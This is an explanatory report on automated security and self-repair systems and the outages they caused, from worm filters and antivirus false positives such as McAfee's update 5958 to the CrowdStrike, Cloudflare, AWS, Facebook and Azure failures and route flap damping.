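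Both systems relied on one long string that stayed the same in every copy of a worm, so a worm could evade them by encrypting itself differently each time. Polygraph (2005), by James Newsome, Karp and Dawn Song, used the fragments that such a worm cannot change, including the command words that the attacked program expects and part of the value that triggers the flaw. Each fragment is too short to serve as a signature on its own because it also appears in harmless traffic, so Polygraph combined several. It required that all of them be present, that they appear in a certain order, or that their combined score pass a threshold. All three systems needed several samples before they could act, and an attacker could supply misleading ones.

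DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had helped pay for the quarantine simulation and the Slammer study. Through its Dynamic Quarantine of Computer-Based Worms program, the agency then tried to combine automatic detection and containment in one system for military networks, where a single command could require every network to take part.

### What replaced the fast worms

Large outbreaks of fast scanning worms became uncommon after 2004, partly because the worms could reach fewer machines. In August 2004 Microsoft began turning on the Windows XP firewall by default, and home routers shielded many other computers from unsolicited connections. A worm's growth rate, K, is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines it can reach, so each shielded computer slowed the spread to all the others.

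Attackers' aims changed as well. Criminals who rented out infected computers to send spam, or stole passwords from them, had good reason to stay unnoticed. They increasingly used e-mail attachments and malicious web pages, where the victim's own computer opens the connection, so there is no scan to detect. Staniford and colleagues had warned in 2002 that a slow worm hidden in normal traffic could compromise 10 million machines. The next big worm, Conficker, appeared in late 2008 and spread through USB drives and weak passwords as well as a Windows flaw, so filters at internet providers would have missed some infections.

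Companies built several pieces of the research into products. Throttling was still a laboratory project when Williamson described it to ITBusiness.ca, but HP later added it to network switches. In 2004, Microsoft put a cruder version in Windows XP that allowed only ten unfinished outgoing connections at a time. File-sharing programs reached the limit, and some of their users installed unofficial patches to remove it.

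Quarantine survived mainly as a condition for joining a network. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, described products that companies could buy to admit a computer only if its patches were current and its antivirus software found it clean. These products sometimes sent rejected computers to a restricted part of the network. Scott Charney of Microsoft had just proposed that internet providers quarantine infected customers' computers and clean them before letting them back online.

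## Security software that disabled the machines it protected, 2007 to 2026

By the time Charney proposed cutting off infected computers, antivirus programs on most office PCs had been quarantining suspect files for years without asking anyone. They compared each file with a list of signatures, which their makers updated every day. This is probably the most widely used autonomous response ever. Most people notice it only when a signature matches a file that Windows needs, because the same mistake then happens on every machine with the update.

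Simultaneous mistakes do more harm than the same number spread over a year. A help desk can fix one wrongly disabled laptop in an hour. If 8,000 fail on the same morning, the help desk has the same few people, and its own computers may be among the 8,000. This makes C in the threshold C/(C + S) much larger than an estimate based on counting single mistakes.

Most of these outages began when the software mistook something harmless for malware and removed it. The largest came from a defective update that crashed both the software and Windows, rather than from a malware detection.

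### McAfee's update 5958

McAfee released signature file 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, according to a company statement in Krebs on Security (2010). The file contained a new signature for W32/Wecorl.a, a fairly minor virus that attacks Windows system files. The signature also matched the genuine svchost.exe in Windows XP Service Pack 3. Much of Windows, including parts of its networking, consists of services that need svchost.exe to run.

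McAfee's program quarantined svchost.exe and, on some machines, deleted it. Those PCs crashed and restarted repeatedly. Most lost their network connection and some could no longer read USB drives, according to IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained*. The fault affected only version 8.7 of the program, and apparently only when a setting for scanning running processes was on. McAfee normally left it off, but a British support firm found that upgrading the company's management software usually turned it on. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, called the result a denial-of-service condition, the same comparison Lee and colleagues had made for responses that shut out legitimate users.

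The management software also sped up the damage, because many companies had set it to distribute new signatures at once to shorten their exposure to new viruses. It could not undo the update because the broken PCs had no network connection, as Bruneau's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (2010) pointed out that afternoon. McAfee withdrew the file and issued a corrected one the same day, but the correction did not restore svchost.exe. ABC13's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) printed the procedure: start the PC in safe mode, copy the new signatures from a disc or USB stick, then restore the missing file. A repair tool followed on Thursday, but technicians had to carry that from desk to desk as well. One of Bruneau's readers repaired some PCs remotely with a script that copied the correction to each PC as it started, but the script worked only where svchost.exe was still in place.

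McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing setup. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a post on the blog 404 Tech Support, gives more detail from a question session with a McAfee engineer. An employee of about 15 years had altered the test environment to match the computers of a government defense customer, and nobody changed it back. Tests in the altered environment did not reveal the problem with Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee also could not quickly withdraw the bad file because it had already copied the file to many servers. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, also faulted the program itself, which he thought should have warned someone before removing a file as important as svchost.exe.

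Nobody published a reliable count of the broken machines. McAfee said the update affected less than half of one percent of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported that the company protected 60 million business users and that some people guessed 300,000 machines were affected, which is exactly half a percent of that total. But a customer can own one PC or tens of thousands, so the percentage is a poor guide to the number of machines. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave an early estimate of 30,000 to 60,000. That looks low, because Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites reports of 50,000 restarting PCs at one multinational alone.

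Counts from single organizations are more reliable. The University of Michigan's medical school lost 8,000 of its 25,000 PCs, according to Infopackets' *McAfee Update Crashes 'Hundreds of Thousands' XP PCs*. The head of a computer forensics firm estimated that each PC took 30 minutes to repair by hand. At that rate, the school would have needed 4,000 hours. About 40% of the computers at the University of Kentucky's hospital failed, and staff turned to paper and messengers (Kentucky Kernel, *McAfee update infects hospital computers*, 2010). About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, a hospital spokeswoman told the Associated Press (Svensson, *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*). Criminals set up websites that offered repairs but installed malware (AFP, *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality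 controls*, 2010).

McAfee offered home users and home offices two free years of its software and the reasonable cost of repairs, such as a technician's visit. Businesses got a year's subscription to an automated check of their McAfee setup, with four hours of remote consulting. Jason noted that small firms got no money for the technicians they had to hire. The offer apparently did not cover indirect losses such as the hospitals' postponed operations. McAfee's chief executive expected the episode to cost at least one or two cents a share, according to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*. McAfee bore only a small part of C, though a larger part than Welchia's author did.

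### Other wrong verdicts

Symantec had made much the same mistake three years earlier. In May 2007, its Norton programs wrongly identified two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as a Trojan horse and quarantined them. Affected PCs showed only a blue screen after a restart. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) explained that the signature matched the files only in certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP. Tests on English-language Windows would therefore not have caught the error. Estimates of the damage ranged from 7,000 PCs to millions, according to Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers*; TechSpot later put the number at nearly 50,000 customers. A lawyer in Guangdong sued Symantec for about $213 (Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007)). Symantec gave its users another year of the antivirus program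 and a free copy of its backup software.

On September 19, 2012, a new Sophos rule mistakenly flagged almost any program that downloads updates, including the updater in Sophos's own antivirus software. Sophos corrected the rule within hours, but many PCs could not fetch the correction because the software had quarantined its own updater. Administrators could change settings from a central console but not release files from quarantine, so someone had to clean up each PC separately (The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware*).

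The worst account comes from an anonymous administrator at a medical facility, in a comment on Liston (2012), *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B*. The facility had set Sophos to move or delete suspect files. Sophos deleted the patient records program's update component, and the program then crashed whenever anyone opened it. The administrator called this a threat to patient safety and wrote that in 16 years no virus had caused as much disruption. Sophos also deleted the updaters for Flash and Java, two frequent targets of attack, from hundreds of the facility's PCs, so those programs stopped getting security fixes. This is one unverified comment, but it fits Sophos's own advice, in iTnews' *Sophos flags its own update as malware*, to set the program to deny access to suspect files it couldn't clean rather than move or delete them.

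A faulty rule can do lasting damage even if the vendor withdraws it within minutes. Webroot's antivirus program relied on a central online service to identify threats, and on April 24, 2017, a faulty rule was active there for 13 minutes. In that time it quarantined legitimate applications and, according to TechTarget, Windows system files. The company tested a repair tool on a small group of customers and released it two days later. On April 27 it was still working through about 130 support requests. Webroot (2017) warned customers not to uninstall the program or empty the quarantine, because either step would have made the files unrecoverable.

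On January 13, 2023, a rule in Microsoft's Defender software began mistakenly matching shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the Start menu and taskbar. The rule was meant to stop Office macros from calling Windows functions directly. Defender deleted the shortcuts, and people could no longer find their programs. The corrected rules did not restore them. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) offered a script that recreated the shortcuts for many common programs. By January 23 the script was in its fifth version and also searched Windows' automatic backup copies. Companies that ran the rule in audit mode, which only records matches, lost no files.

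Defender made another such mistake in 2026. Somebody had obtained code-signing certificates from the company DigiCert, which attackers could use to make malware look legitimate, and Microsoft hurriedly added a detection for them on April 30. The detection also matched DigiCert's root certificates, which Windows uses to check that many websites and programs are genuine, and administrators reported that Defender had removed them (Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Within days Microsoft released an update that should restore the certificates automatically, according to Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*. By then some organizations had taken the alarms for a real infection and rebuilt entire systems, which was harder to undo than the removal of the certificates.

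In September 2026, Defender's link checker blocked ordinary Google links as malware (WinFuture, *Safe Link spinnt*, 2026). This was a nuisance, but it didn't destroy anything.

### Updates that crash the host

The outage of July 19, 2024, came from CrowdStrike's Falcon, a program that companies use to detect and block intrusions. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can watch every program start, block an action before it takes effect, resist malware that tries to switch it off, and run faster. *Lesson's Learned from July 19th, 2024* (Vrdoljak and Haberny, 2025), written by employees of a security provider, argues that such a product would be much less effective outside the kernel. But an unhandled error in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails.

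CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the error arose:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition listed 21 fields that a detection rule could check, but the code supplied only 20 values.
2. The test rules, and the first rules that customers received, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked up the missing value.
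3. On July 19 the company sent out a rule that required a specific value there. The program that checked new rules assumed that all 21 values would be available, and approved it.
4. Falcon tried to read the 21st value of a list of 20, reached into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

The rule was meant to collect information about new attack techniques. It did not wrongly flag any file as malicious, and a detector with no false positives would have crashed in the same way.

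CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's count, it had by then crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total (The Verge, *CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, says Microsoft*). Falcon loads early in startup to catch malware that also loads early, so many machines crashed again before they could download the correction, and technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was back to about 99% of its usual level.

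CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, updating a few machines first and the rest only if those kept working. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that neither precaution applied to detection rules, which the company treated as data and sent to everyone at once so that customers could respond quickly to new threats. A customer who had stayed two versions behind could still crash if that version already contained the new detection method.

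Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. Its bot management service scores each request by how likely it is that a person rather than a program sent it, and website owners can block requests with low scores. The service reads the characteristics it checks from a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every server, where the software crashed because the file exceeded a fixed size limit, according to a post-mortem by chief executive Matthew Prince quoted in Willison (2025). Visitors to thousands of sites got error messages. Measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), a monitoring company, support this account, since the errors appeared when bot management tried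 to evaluate a request.

Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and Cloudflare had restored everything in just under six (Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025)). The bad file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software. The older version kept running but failed to compute scores and gave every visitor a zero, so sites that blocked low scores turned real people away. Some companies improvised ways around Cloudflare during the outage, and Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them, including who had approved the changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

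Cloudflare failed again on December 5, for about 25 minutes. According to its post-mortem, the company was gradually introducing a firewall change to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed an old bug in the firewall, and sites that handled about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

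| Product and date | Trigger | Automatic action | Machines affected | Time to repair | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, May 2007 | Signature for a Trojan horse | Quarantined two Windows files | Estimates from 7,000 to millions | Unknown; manual repair | Signature matched Chinese-language Windows files |
| McAfee, April 2010 | Signature for W32/Wecorl.a | Quarantined or deleted svchost.exe | Guesses up to 300,000 | Hours to days | Broad signature; altered test environment |
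| Sophos, September 2012 | Rule against a supposed malicious updater | Quarantined or deleted updaters | Unknown | Unknown; manual repair | Rule matched most updaters |
| Webroot, April 2017 | Rule live for 13 minutes | Quarantined applications and Windows files | Unknown | Two days until repair tool | Rule error |
| Defender, January 2023 | Rule on Office macros | Deleted shortcuts | Unknown | Ten days or more; some files lost | Faulty detection logic |
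| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Rule on named pipes | None; Windows crashed | 8.5 million | About 99% in ten days | 21 fields, 20 values |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized feature file | None on newer software, which crashed; blocked visitors on older | Thousands of websites | Just under 6 hours | Duplicate database entries |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off a testing tool | None; firewall code failed | Sites with 28% of its traffic | 25 minutes | Old bug; change sent everywhere at once |
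| Defender, April 2026 | Detection for misused certificates | Removed root certificates | Unknown | Days | Broad rule written in haste |

### What false-alarm tests measure

Independent laboratories test how often antivirus programs flag harmless files. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives runs each product, with an internet connection and current updates, against a collection of clean files and counts the false alarms. *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017) reported 2 for Avira, 96 for Symantec's Norton and 125 for CrowdStrike. These figures are too old to rank today's products, but they show how much products can differ on the same files.

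Such a count does not reflect what the flagged files do. AV-Comparatives pointed out that many of CrowdStrike's false alarms would not have mattered much to the companies that buy it, since several involved games. The laboratory still counts alarms on obscure files because, as *False Alarm Test September 2017* (2017) argues, the rule behind such an alarm is probably still in the product and could flag a more important file next time. The Sophos case supports this, because the rule that disabled a records program also flagged updaters that users could have done without for a week.

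The tests are much less useful for predicting outages. They measure how a product behaves with the signatures of a particular day, but McAfee withdrew update 5958 within hours and Webroot's faulty rule lasted 13 minutes, so a laboratory would have caught either only by testing during that time. Counting false alarms also doesn't detect bugs like the one in Falcon. A buyer worried about outages would learn more from how a company releases its updates.

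### Which remedies would have worked

Staged rollouts would have helped in most of these cases. CrowdStrike adopted them for detection rules after July 2024. A new rule now goes to a small test group and then to larger groups, and the company waits at each step to check for crashes or a jump in detections. If it had sent the July rule to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Trend Micro, another security company, had a milder failure in August 2026, when an update stopped its monitoring component from running. It was releasing the update in batches, so it could postpone the next batch for Japan and Europe while it sent out a fix (Trend Micro (2026)).

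A staged rollout catches a faulty update only if the first machines to receive it resemble the rest and someone is watching for the right symptom. A trial on American PCs would have missed Symantec's error. Defender's deletion of shortcuts caused no crashes, so only a count of deletions or complaints from users would have revealed it. Staging one change also does little good if engineers can make the next one everywhere at once, as happened in Cloudflare's December outage.

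Waiting also leaves customers unprotected for longer. In 2010 McAfee's engineer advised customers to delay new signatures and let others find the faults, and Pescatore gave similar advice. Jason asked what would happen if everybody did that. If all customers wait four hours, they all discover the fault four hours later. A staged rollout avoids this because the maker decides who goes first. Jason also rightly asked how many of his organization's detections came from the newest signatures. The answer would give an estimate of D, the damage that a delay allows. Companies had been speeding up their updates for years without publishing such an estimate. D would be large for a worm like Slammer, but even a signature released to everyone at once would have come too late to stop Slammer.

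A second remedy is a protected list of files that the software must never remove. McAfee promised one after update 5958. Such a list would have prevented that outage, and Symantec's too if it had included the Chinese versions of the files. If it had also covered certificates, it would have stopped Defender from removing DigiCert's. It would not have helped the medical facility, whose records program was unlikely to be on the list. For cases like that, McAfee planned a laboratory where customers could submit a copy of their standard PC setup for testing with each update. The list must identify files by their exact contents or a valid digital signature, because a list that used names would also protect malware named svchost.exe.

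Restoring files from quarantine limits the damage after a mistake, whether accidental or provoked by an attacker. It worked for Webroot's customers, though slowly. It fails when the software has deleted the file. In an earlier McAfee case, the company had a tool for restoring quarantined files but was still looking into whether it could recover deleted ones (eWeek's *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos*). Restoring also fails when it depends on something the software has disabled, such as the machine's network connection (McAfee) or the updater (Sophos). Staff who have rehearsed a rollback only on healthy machines can miss this problem.

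None of that helps when an update crashes the software. CrowdStrike responded by making Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. Cloudflare decided that its software should respond to a bad file by going back to the last good one or letting traffic through without a score. Letting traffic through keeps websites available, but it also lets anyone who can break the scoring get past it.

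## Self-healing networks and the outages they worsened, 1998 to 2026

Software that goes back to its last good file when a new one is faulty, as Cloudflare's is now supposed to, is repairing itself. A self-healing network does the same on a larger scale, in a loop of four steps:

1. It monitors the network, for example by sending every server a test message every few seconds.
2. It diagnoses what has failed from the missing or late replies.
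3. It acts, by restarting a machine, moving its work elsewhere or sending traffic along another path.
4. It checks whether the fault has gone, and starts again if not.

Like attack detection, the second step is weak because it relies on indirect evidence. When a server doesn't reply to a test message, the server may be dead, the link to it may be down, or the machine that sent the message may be overloaded. Restarting the server helps only if it is dead; otherwise, the restart takes a working server out of service.

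Alarms from repair software are genuine much more often than those from attack detectors, because faults are far more common than break-ins. Most of the software's mistakes are small, but the serious outages came when many machines made the same mistake at once.

### Route flap damping

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and by which path. If a bad cable makes a route disappear and return repeatedly, or "flap", routers all over the world have to process every change. In the early 1990s this sometimes crashed them, according to *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006), written for RIPE, a forum of European network operators.

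Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to make routers ignore such routes for a while. The standard that describes it, Villamizar (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, set the goal of doing so without delaying the recovery of well-behaved routes. A router keeps a penalty score for each route that it hears from each neighbor. On Cisco's routers, the default rules were:

- The router adds 1,000 points when the neighbor withdraws the route, and 500 when the route's details change, such as the path it takes.
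- The penalty halves every 15 minutes, so a penalty p falls to p × 2^(−t/15) after t minutes.
- When the penalty passes 2,000, the router suppresses the route, which means that it stops using it.
- When the penalty falls below 750, the router uses the route again. It never suppresses a route for more than an hour at a time.

Suppose a route disappears three times, two minutes apart. The first withdrawal brings the penalty to 1,000, which decays to 912 before the second raises it to 1,912. It then decays to 1,743 before the third raises it to 2,743, so the router suppresses the route. The penalty then takes 15 × log₂(2,743/750), or about 28 minutes, to fall to 750, even if somebody replaces the cable at once.

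*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) credits damping with making internet routing much more stable in the mid-1990s. RIPE strongly recommended damping in 1998, with exemptions for important "golden networks". McAfee promised a similar list of protected files after its 2010 outage.

But Mao and colleagues found that one brief failure could also cause routers to suppress a working route. When a route disappears, a router switches to its next-best path and announces that path to its neighbors. If that path depends on the same lost link, the router soon has to switch again. In their example, five networks all connect to one another, network 1 leads to the destination, and an outside router reaches the group only through network 5. Network 1 withdraws its route once. Over the next minute or so, network 5 announces three different detours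 to the outside router, none of which works, and then withdraws the route. At 500 points for each detour and 1,000 for the withdrawal, the total is 2,500, less a little decay, which is enough for suppression. If network 1 restores the route a few minutes later, the outside router still ignores it until at least 15 minutes have passed. In simulations of larger groups, the delay reached an hour, compared with under 30 seconds without damping.

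Operators already knew something about this effect. A 2002 message titled *RIPE's Route Flap Damping* reported severe cases that July and noted that RIPE's documents had described the effect since 1998, though less clearly. Pei, Massey and Zhang later found in simulations that damping works as intended only when a route flaps persistently.

Mao and colleagues proposed a fix that would ignore the pattern of changes typical of a search for detours, but router makers did not adopt it. In May 2006 Smith and Panigl advised operators to switch damping off, because "the cure has become worse than the disease". They cited a measurement in which one withdrawal had produced 41 routing events a few networks away. By then, routers were also fast enough to handle the flapping. In the earlier threshold, C/(C + S), the benefit of acting correctly (S) had shrunk, but the harm from a mistake (C) had not.

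RIPE reversed its advice in January 2013, after new measurements suggested that damping was usable with a higher threshold. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, give the results for one week in 2010:

| Suppression threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Share of all blocks | Routing updates, compared with no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 53% |
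| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 89% |

At the old threshold of 2,000, damping nearly halved the number of updates but suppressed more than one address block in eight. Only 3% of blocks had caused 36% of the messages, so most of the other suppressed blocks were probably not causing the problem. Pelsser and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggested a test mode that calculates penalties without suppressing anything, like the audit mode that spared some companies when Defender deleted shortcuts. But they told router makers to keep the default to avoid disrupting existing networks, so an operator who turned damping on without changing the threshold would still get the setting they called "overly aggressive".

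### Healthy machines treated as failed

Damping usually cut off one destination at a time, but the repair software of a large cloud provider can remove thousands of machines at once. The best accounts of the resulting outages are the operators' own post-mortems, which are detailed, though the operators choose what to disclose. Only one of the outages below, Microsoft's in 2024, involved an attack. The rest began with faults or with mistakes by the operators' engineers.

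Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage. Its Elastic Block Store keeps several copies of each customer's virtual disk, or volume, on different machines. When a machine loses contact with another that holds a copy, it treats that machine as failed, looks for free space elsewhere and makes a new copy there. AWS calls this re-mirroring, and finding the space normally takes milliseconds. Customers cannot use the volume until the system has settled which copy is the main one, because two main copies could end up with different data.

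On April 21, 2011, engineers upgrading an AWS network in Virginia mistakenly moved its traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it. *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (AWS, 2011) reports that this cut many storage machines off from one another. When the engineers reversed the change and the connections came back, the machines all searched for space to make new copies of their data instead of reconnecting to the machines they had been paired with. They used up the free space and kept searching. The flood of requests triggered a rare bug that crashed more machines, whose volumes then needed new copies too. About 13% of the volumes in that zone, a separate part of the region's data centers, became unusable.

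Engineers stopped the spread nearly 11 hours after the first mistake by blocking the pointless requests for space. The block made it harder to add storage, because the new machines had to negotiate with the old ones in the same way. Most volumes were working again after a day and a half and others took until the fourth day, but AWS could not properly restore 0.07%.

Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021, involved a similar false signal. The company's name servers, which answer DNS lookups, were at many small sites around the world. Each site was set to stop announcing its routes if it lost contact with Facebook's data centers. This works well when one site fails, because users are sent to another. That day, a command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the whole backbone, the private network that joins the data centers, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. Every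 site lost contact with the data centers and withdrew its routes. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains that the name servers were still running, but users could not reach them.

The withdrawal probably did little extra harm to users, whose apps could not have reached the data centers anyway. It mainly hurt the repair work, because many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages stopped working without the name servers. Their backup connection to the data centers was also down, so they had to travel to buildings designed to keep intruders out and work on equipment that was hard to alter. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted in *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM, thought the company was negligent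 for letting one command have such consequences.

On September 29, 2026, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service failed intermittently in a Swedish region for nearly six hours. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) traces the start to a routine update that cleared stored data at the busiest time of day. Requests to a supporting service rose to about 20 times their normal level, and its machines ran out of network connections. To pass its health check, each machine had to connect to a database. The database was working, but the machines could not open new connections to it, so they failed the check and restarted automatically. This left fewer machines to handle the same requests, and those machines then failed too.

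Microsoft's engineers tried different numbers of machines and gave them more computing power, without success. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database, and the service recovered within 18 minutes. The original surge would have caused some disruption whatever the software did, but the review attributes most of the outage's length to the restarts.

### Repair systems that broke down

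In October 2025, it was the repair system itself that failed at AWS. DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, spreads its traffic over a large number of machines. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the latest list into the name system. AWS runs three in separate places so that the loss of one does no harm. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of them collided late on October 19:

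1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, started to apply it and ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the newer list with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
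4. The second Enactor, tidying up, deleted the old list because it was so far out of date. This left the main address with no machines at all.
5. The missing list also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the record in just over two and a half hours. By then, AWS's system for managing its physical servers, which relied on DynamoDB, had lost track of many of them. When it tried to register them all again at once, the attempts timed out before it could finish. New servers did not start until engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

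A second automatic system then prolonged the disruption. AWS's load balancers spread requests over many machines, and a health checker removes any that stop responding. New machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed one check and passed the next, and the checker kept removing and restoring them. This cycle resembled the flapping that damping was meant to suppress. The extra work slowed the checker, which triggered another automatic step that took capacity out of service across a whole zone. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched that step off, which returned the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors.

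Most services had recovered about 14 and a half hours after the start, but AWS needed about 28 hours to restore the last customers' systems on Redshift, another of its database services. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) put the main disruption at over 15 hours and listed Slack and Snapchat among the services affected. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

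Microsoft's outage of July 30, 2024, started with an attack that flooded Azure Front Door, a service that delivers websites and apps, with connection requests. Microsoft first said that an error in its defenses had amplified the attack, according to SecurityWeek. But according to its preliminary review, reproduced in IsDown's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), the protection system automatically absorbed the half-hour flood with little effect on customers. The trouble started an hour later, when the system tried to return traffic to its normal routes.

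A local power cut prevented one European site from updating its routes, so European traffic kept passing through the protection system. That alone would have done no harm, but an older configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe there, and the combined load caused congestion. Engineers cleared most of it in about two hours. Microsoft Azure's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that one device kept attracting traffic after the network sent it a command to stop, and engineers could not reach it when they repeated the command. They had to remove it from the network, and the last errors ended about eight hours after the incident began. SecurityWeek, citing the BBC, reported effects on water utilities, courts and banks.

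The automatic defense acted correctly in this case, and undoing its action caused the damage. The main argument for letting software act alone is that its actions can be reversed, but here the reversal depends on the same routers, power supplies and commands as the original action.

### How often automatic repair works

Successful repairs seldom get a post-mortem, so these outages are a poor guide to how often repair software fails. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) examined Facebook's records. Software repaired 99.7% of the problems with rack switches, which connect the servers in one rack, and 75% of those with core devices, which connect whole data centers to the backbone. Many repairs were as simple as switching a port off and on again.

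People had to deal with only three in every 1,000 problems with rack switches, and no company could hire enough technicians to fix the other 997 by hand as quickly. But the software did worst on the core devices, where a fault affects the most people. The figures also count only successful repairs and omit disruptions that the software caused. Three years later, the same company lost its whole backbone for an afternoon, but a single event like that barely changes a success rate, however many people it affects.

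AWS's 2011 outage offers a rough comparison. Customers could keep a database in one zone or pay for a second copy in another, to which AWS's software would switch if the first failed. At the worst point, 45% of the single-zone databases in the affected zone were stuck. AWS reported that 2.5% of the databases with a second copy, counted across the whole region, failed to switch automatically. Many of the region's two-copy databases presumably had no need to switch, so the failure rate among those that did may have been higher. Where the switch failed, a bug had kept the software from determining whether switching would lose data, so a person had to decide. This delayed recovery for some customers but protected their data.

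A more recent success came a day after the Swedish outage. On September 30, 2026, a delayed update reached many of Azure's network gateways at once, and their requests for settings overwhelmed the service that supplied those settings. Some gateways connecting customers' offices to Azure came in pairs, so that one could work while the other updated. An automated health check marked the first gateway as ready too early, so the update moved on to the second while the first still had no settings, and these customers lost their connection. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the gateways automatically loaded the last good settings from their own storage and reconnected. Engineers needed over three and a half hours more to fix the overloaded service.

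### Why the failures spread

The health checks in these outages mostly measured something that many machines shared. If each of Facebook's sites lost contact with the data centers 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 20 sites would do so at the same moment would be 0.01^20, which is effectively zero. When all 20 fail the test together, the cause is almost certainly the backbone or the test itself, and the 20 reports provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, a second intrusion detector adds little evidence when it reacts to the same harmless file transfer as the first. Repair software could therefore treat a sudden mass failure as a reason to doubt the test, and keep some machines in service whatever the result.

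A false signal does much more harm when the software acts on many servers at once. If servers run at a share u of their capacity and the software removes a share r of them, the load on the rest rises to u/(1 − r). When servers are 70% busy, the software can remove just under 30% of them without overloading the rest. If it removes more, the remaining servers become overloaded, fail their own checks and are removed too. In 2011 the scarce resource was free storage rather than computing power, but the arithmetic was similar.

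AWS responded to the 2025 outage by planning a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. With such a limit, if half the servers really have died, the load balancer will keep sending some users to dead ones. A sensible compromise is to pre-approve small removals and to call a person before large ones, which are rarer and more likely to rest on a false signal. After 2011, AWS increased its spare storage and changed its software to wait longer between attempts and to try the old copies first.

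Recovery took longest when the tools needed for it depended on the failed network. Facebook's engineers lost their tools along with the name servers, and in 2025 AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could continue the recovery. The Azure gateways recovered faster because they kept a copy of their settings and so did not need the overloaded service. The copy might have been out of date, but old settings were a small risk for a gateway that was already offline.

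Facebook had also rehearsed large failures for years by shutting down whole data centers, though it had never rehearsed the loss of its entire backbone. The drills helped its engineers restart everything gradually, without a surge in traffic or power use that could have caused further crashes.

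## The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013 to 2016

Repair software like that of AWS and Facebook can restart a machine or restore old settings, but it can't remove a flaw from a program, because that takes new code. In 2013 DARPA launched a contest for software that could write such code itself. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, exploits and patches software flaws with no human help.

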